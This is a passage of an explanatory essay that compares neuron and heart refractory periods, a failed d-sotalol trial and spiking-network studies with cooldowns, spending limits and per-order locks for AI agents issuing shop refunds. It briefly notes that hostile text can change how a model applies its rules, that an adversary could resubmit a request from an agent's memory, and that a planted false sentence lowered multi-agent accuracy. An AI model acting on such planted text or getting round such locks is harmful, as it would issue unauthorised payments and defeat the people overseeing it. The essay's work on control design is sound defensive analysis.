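An agent's plan can stay in its history word for word for weeks. The shop can imitate fading in the gateway's queue by dropping each waiting refund after, say, an hour unless the customer confirms that the money is still owed. No customer is waiting for a duplicate that the agent created by mistake, so it would usually expire. But some customers with valid claims will miss the confirmation message and lose their place in the queue. Expiry also leaves the agent's own memory intact, and an adversary could use it to submit the request again.

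### Seizures happen despite refractory periods

In an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire excessively and in step, although each has a refractory period. *Seizure-Induced Potentiation of AMPA Receptor-Mediated Synaptic Transmission in the Entorhinal Cortex* reports that neighbouring neurons fired salvos of spikes during seizure-like events. A refractory period of two milliseconds still permits up to 500 spikes a second. A cap on the rate prevents runaway activity only if it is lower than the rate that does harm. Similarly, a ten-minute cooldown stops an agent from sending fifty refunds in a minute but permits 144 a day.

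Neurons also have slower mechanisms that limit firing. After a spike, the voltage dips below its resting level, a dip called afterhyperpolarisation. The fast part lasts a few milliseconds and the medium part 10–100 milliseconds. A slow part can last for seconds, but it usually appears only after a series of spikes, as calcium builds up inside the cell. The slow part therefore depends on the cell's recent activity, unlike the refractory period, which responds only to the last spike.

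Other cells also restrain neurons by releasing GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. Ghafouri, Fathollahi and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Low Frequency Stimulation on Spontaneous Inhibitory and Excitatory Post-Synaptic Currents*, note that researchers have long associated seizures with too much excitation and too little GABA. This can't be the whole explanation, because the entorhinal cortex study cites earlier work in which currents through the channels that GABA opens dominated during the bursts.

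A plain cooldown copies only the fastest of these brakes. A limit on the total over a day or a month corresponds to the slow one, and a separate program or person able to stop the agent corresponds to inhibition. The shop needs both to protect itself against an error that repeats slowly.

However, more braking is not always safer. *H- and m-channel overexpression promotes seizure-like events* describes a computer model of a small network of neurons. When its cells had too much of two slow brakes, the network developed seizure-like activity, because the brakes also impaired the inhibitory neurons that normally restrain the others. A designer could make a similar mistake with a monitoring agent that freezes a shop's bank account when it detects fraud. If each refund started a ten-minute cooldown on all high-impact actions involving the account, the agent would be unable to freeze it during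 that time, when a freeze might be needed. The cooldown should not apply to actions that only stop other actions.

### Heart muscle

Skeletal muscles have refractory periods of about 1–3 milliseconds, but each twitch lasts much longer, so a nerve can trigger the next twitch before the muscle has relaxed. The twitches then merge into a steady pull, which is how a person holds up a heavy bag. A steady pull would be fatal in the heart, which pumps blood only if it relaxes and refills between beats. A heart cell's refractory period lasts about a quarter of a second, nearly as long as the contraction, so the muscle has begun to relax before it can contract again. *CellExcite* describes this long refractory period as a safety mechanism.

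Heart muscle is probably a closer model for a cooldown than the neuron, because the length of its pause suits the needs of the whole organ. The pause also rarely interferes with normal beats. At 70 beats a minute, beats are about 0.86 seconds apart, so a pause of a quarter of a second blocks only impulses that arrive abnormally early. A cooldown can work like this for rare deployments, but not at a busy refund desk.

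The method researchers use to measure the heart's refractory period could also help a company choose a cooldown. In *Long-term functional and structural preservation of precision-cut human myocardium*, researchers tested slices of living human heart muscle by following each regular electrical pulse with an extra one and shortening the gap between them in steps from 1,000 to 250 milliseconds. They defined the refractory period as the longest gap that failed to produce two distinct contractions.

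A company could test its deployments similarly by releasing pairs of harmless changes, closer and closer together, until its staff could no longer tell which change had caused which effect. The cooldown should be longer than the gap at which this happens. For example, if sales figures take 40 minutes to reflect a website change, staff won't know which of two changes made 20 minutes apart reduced sales.

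The heart's pause isn't complete protection, since it doesn't rule out re-entry.

### A drug that lengthened the pause

If the heart's pause prevents some dangerous rhythms, a longer pause might prevent more. Theory gave good reason to expect this, because a re-entrant wave needs a longer path when the refractory period is longer. Doctors also had an urgent reason to try it. The published plan of the SWORD trial, *Survival with oral d-sotalol in patients with left ventricular dysfunction* (1995), notes that sudden death accounted for up to half the deaths among people whose hearts had weakened after a heart attack. Early trials of another drug that prolongs the heart cell's spike had been promising.

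*Pharmacologic Management for Ventricular Arrhythmias* explains that sotalol blocks a potassium channel that helps end the spike, which lengthens both the spike and the refractory period. Sotalol's other main effect is to block the action of adrenaline, but SWORD used d-sotalol, a form of the drug that has almost none of this effect.

*Effect of d-sotalol on mortality in patients with left ventricular dysfunction* (Waldo, Camm and colleagues, 1996) reports a trial in patients whose main pumping chamber ejected 40% or less of its blood with each beat, compared with more than half in a healthy heart. Some had had a heart attack 6–42 days earlier. The others had had one longer ago and had symptoms of heart failure. The investigators randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to d-sotalol, starting at 100 milligrams twice a day and doubling the dose if the patient tolerated it.

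The trial ended early, after 3,121 of the planned 6,400 patients had joined, because more people were dying on the drug:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-sotalol | 1,549 | 78 | 5.0% |
| Placebo | 1,572 | 48 | 3.1% |

The risk of death was 1.65 times as high with d-sotalol (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.36). Waldo and colleagues presumed that abnormal heart rhythms had caused the extra deaths. Two years later, *Mortality in the survival with oral D-sotalol (SWORD) trial* (Pratt, Camm and colleagues, 1998) reported very little objective evidence that any particular rhythm disturbance was the cause. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a later review, also questions the presumption. It adds that patients in the trial could stay on doses that prolonged the heart's electrical recovery to an extent that would be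 "inconceivable in a modern trial".

Not every drug of this type raises mortality. In *Effect of dofetilide in patients with recent myocardial infarction*, a related drug left the death rate unchanged in similar patients. SWORD shows only that lengthening a natural pause from outside can do harm, even when a good theory supports it.

### Two standards for borrowing from biology

Two papers from 2026 borrow ideas from the brain to control AI agents, but they make different claims about what they borrowed. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent reason through a set of rules before each consequential action, then proceed, correct itself or ask a person. They compare the language model to the brain, the text it can take in at once to working memory, and the rule check to a person's ability to suppress an impulse. They call this "a functional parallel"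 rather than a metaphor.

By this standard, a cooldown only partly resembles a neuron's refractory period. Both limit repetition and can stop an action from triggering itself again. But a cooldown doesn't restore anything in the agent, and it gives people time to intervene, a purpose the refractory period doesn't serve.

Bandara and colleagues also argue that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than as an external filter, partly because research on human organisations finds that people follow rules more reliably once they have internalised them. The neuron's pause is also internal, but it doesn't depend on a decision to wait, because an inactivated channel can't open. The comparison therefore doesn't support asking the agent to observe its own cooldown. The nearest equivalent in the shop is payment software that can't pay twice, whatever the agent has decided.

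Bandara and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison that support the same conclusion. A model may give different answers to the same question about a rule, it reads the rules afresh in every session, and hostile text can change how it applies them. Reasoning about rules may still prevent many bad requests, but the lock has to work even when that reasoning fails.

In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) claim a narrower connection with neurons: "a shared computational principle, not a shared mechanism". In some models of the cortex, inhibition grows with excitation, so it cancels strong input that many cells share and lets weak signals through. Siboni and colleagues use the same arithmetic to filter messages between agents. They removed parts of the filter one by one to find out which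 mattered.

The cooldown meets the first part of this standard because it caps the rate of refunds, as *Towards a faithful stochastic model for brain digital twins* (2026) describes for spikes. The condition for an endless loop also carries over from heart tissue to a ring of agents, because it depends only on timing. But a Geiger counter's dead time follows the same arithmetic, so the neuron illustrates the principle but isn't evidence that a cooldown makes agents safer. That evidence would have to come from testing a cooldown on working agents and removing its parts one at a time.

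### Refractory periods in artificial networks

Researchers have run this kind of test on spiking neural networks, which are AI systems whose units send brief pulses like a neuron's spikes. The units in most of these networks have no refractory period. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating the Refractory Period into Spiking Neural Networks through Spike-Triggered Threshold Dynamics*, added one by raising a unit's threshold for one time step after it fires. On CIFAR10-DVS, a set of 10,000 event-camera recordings of everyday objects and animals, the results were:

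| Type of pause | Threshold multiplied by | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 76.77% |
| Relative | 1.4 | 78.02% |
| Relative | 1.5 | 78.96% |
| Relative | 1.6 | 78.54% |
| Absolute | 100 | 78.33% |

Every version with a pause did better than the one without. The comparison between relative and absolute pauses is much less certain, because the test used only a tenth of the recordings, and a gap of 0.63 percentage points amounts to about six recordings. Longer pauses made the network less accurate, probably because the units could not pass on enough information in the few time steps available.

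The pause also made the network more resistant to noise. On clean images of handwritten digits, the network scored above 99% with or without the pause, but under some kinds of heavy noise it was nearly 20 percentage points more accurate with the pause. In the middle layers of the network for CIFAR10-DVS, the pause cut firing by nearly 30%.

In *Neuronal Self-Adaptation Enhances Capacity and Robustness of Representation in Spiking Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a slower brake. Each unit has a running total that rises with every spike and with the unit's voltage, and retains 80% of its value from one time step to the next. A high total weakens incoming signals and pushes the voltage further down after a spike. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the network scored 79.30% with both effects. Removing the weakening of signals lowered the score to 79.22%, while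 removing the deeper drop after a spike lowered it to 77.43%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the deeper drop, which depends on the unit's recent history.

*Biologically Realistic Dynamics for Nonlinear Classification in CMOS+X Neurons* (2026) describes an electronic neuron with an absolute refractory period, which keeps it from responding to the second of two pulses that arrive close together. Without this period, the neuron could fire twice and give the wrong answer to a simple logic problem.

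Other designers leave the pause out. *Scaling Up Resonate-and-Fire Networks for Fast Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a full reset after each spike would prevent the network from calculating many time steps in parallel, so its units rely on an oscillation that dies away by itself. A shared cooldown similarly forces the gateway to decide on refunds one at a time.

These results show that a short pause can filter out noise without losing much of the signal, and that a longer one can lose too much. They are not evidence about safety, because they concern classification and no spike in such a network does any harm.

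### A threshold that falls gradually

One idea from neurons still applies to AI agents: the requirement for acting again can rise after an action and then gradually relax. This doesn't depend on the agent needing rest, and the requirement can vary with the size of the action, which the neuron's version doesn't.

Suppose the extra score needed after a refund is proportional to the amount, with the decay used earlier, so that a $500 refund causes a full lock of ten minutes. A $50 refund then raises the required score only from 0.70 to 0.76, and no refund up to $250 causes a full lock. A $5,000 refund causes a full lock of about 43 minutes. If each refund adds to what remains from the last, the requirement also gradually slows a long series of refunds, but it does not delay the large refund that triggers the lock.

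The spiking networks support this idea only mildly, because the relative pause did barely better than the absolute one. The practical argument, that well-supported claims face shorter delays, is still stronger.

### Damping echoes between agents

The other surviving idea is to prevent activity from feeding on its own output, as the inactivated stretch of an axon prevents a spike from doing. Siboni and colleagues provide evidence that echoes do harm among agents, although they studied messages rather than payments. They gave groups of agents problems in which the evidence available to everyone pointed to a wrong answer or to none, while a few agents held the facts needed for the right one. The agents kept repeating the shared evidence as they talked. In groups of 64, each shared sentence reached an agent's inbox about 41 times per round.

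To separate the effect of repetition from everything else, they also gave single agents all the necessary facts, with or without eight extra copies of each sentence that the agent already had:

| Model and task | Correct without copies | Correct with eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, group-decision problems | 78% | 70% |
| Olmo-3-7B, group-decision problems | 67% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, navigation puzzles | 75% | 25% |
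| Olmo-3-7B, navigation puzzles | 54% | 9% |

The filter delivers a piece of evidence at most once per round, and only to agents that don't already have it. In groups of 16 and 32, accuracy on the group-decision problems was 78–86% with the filter and 42–53% when every copy got through. Limiting the amount of text did not help by itself. Groups that received a random selection of the same length were 68–86 percentage points less accurate than groups with the filter.

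This suggests that a cooldown is a crude way to keep an agent from reacting to its own actions, because it limits how many actions the agent takes without checking what they are. In an axon, the refractory period is enough to stop an impulse from turning back, but an agent may return to the notice of its own refund after the cooldown has ended. It is better for the gateway to recognise the repetition, for example by locking each order after its first refund until an employee approves another.

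Recognising repetition also has limits. The filter doesn't check whether a message is true, and accuracy fell by 6–8 points when the researchers planted one false sentence. A lock on each order doesn't stop an agent from repeating a mistake across orders.
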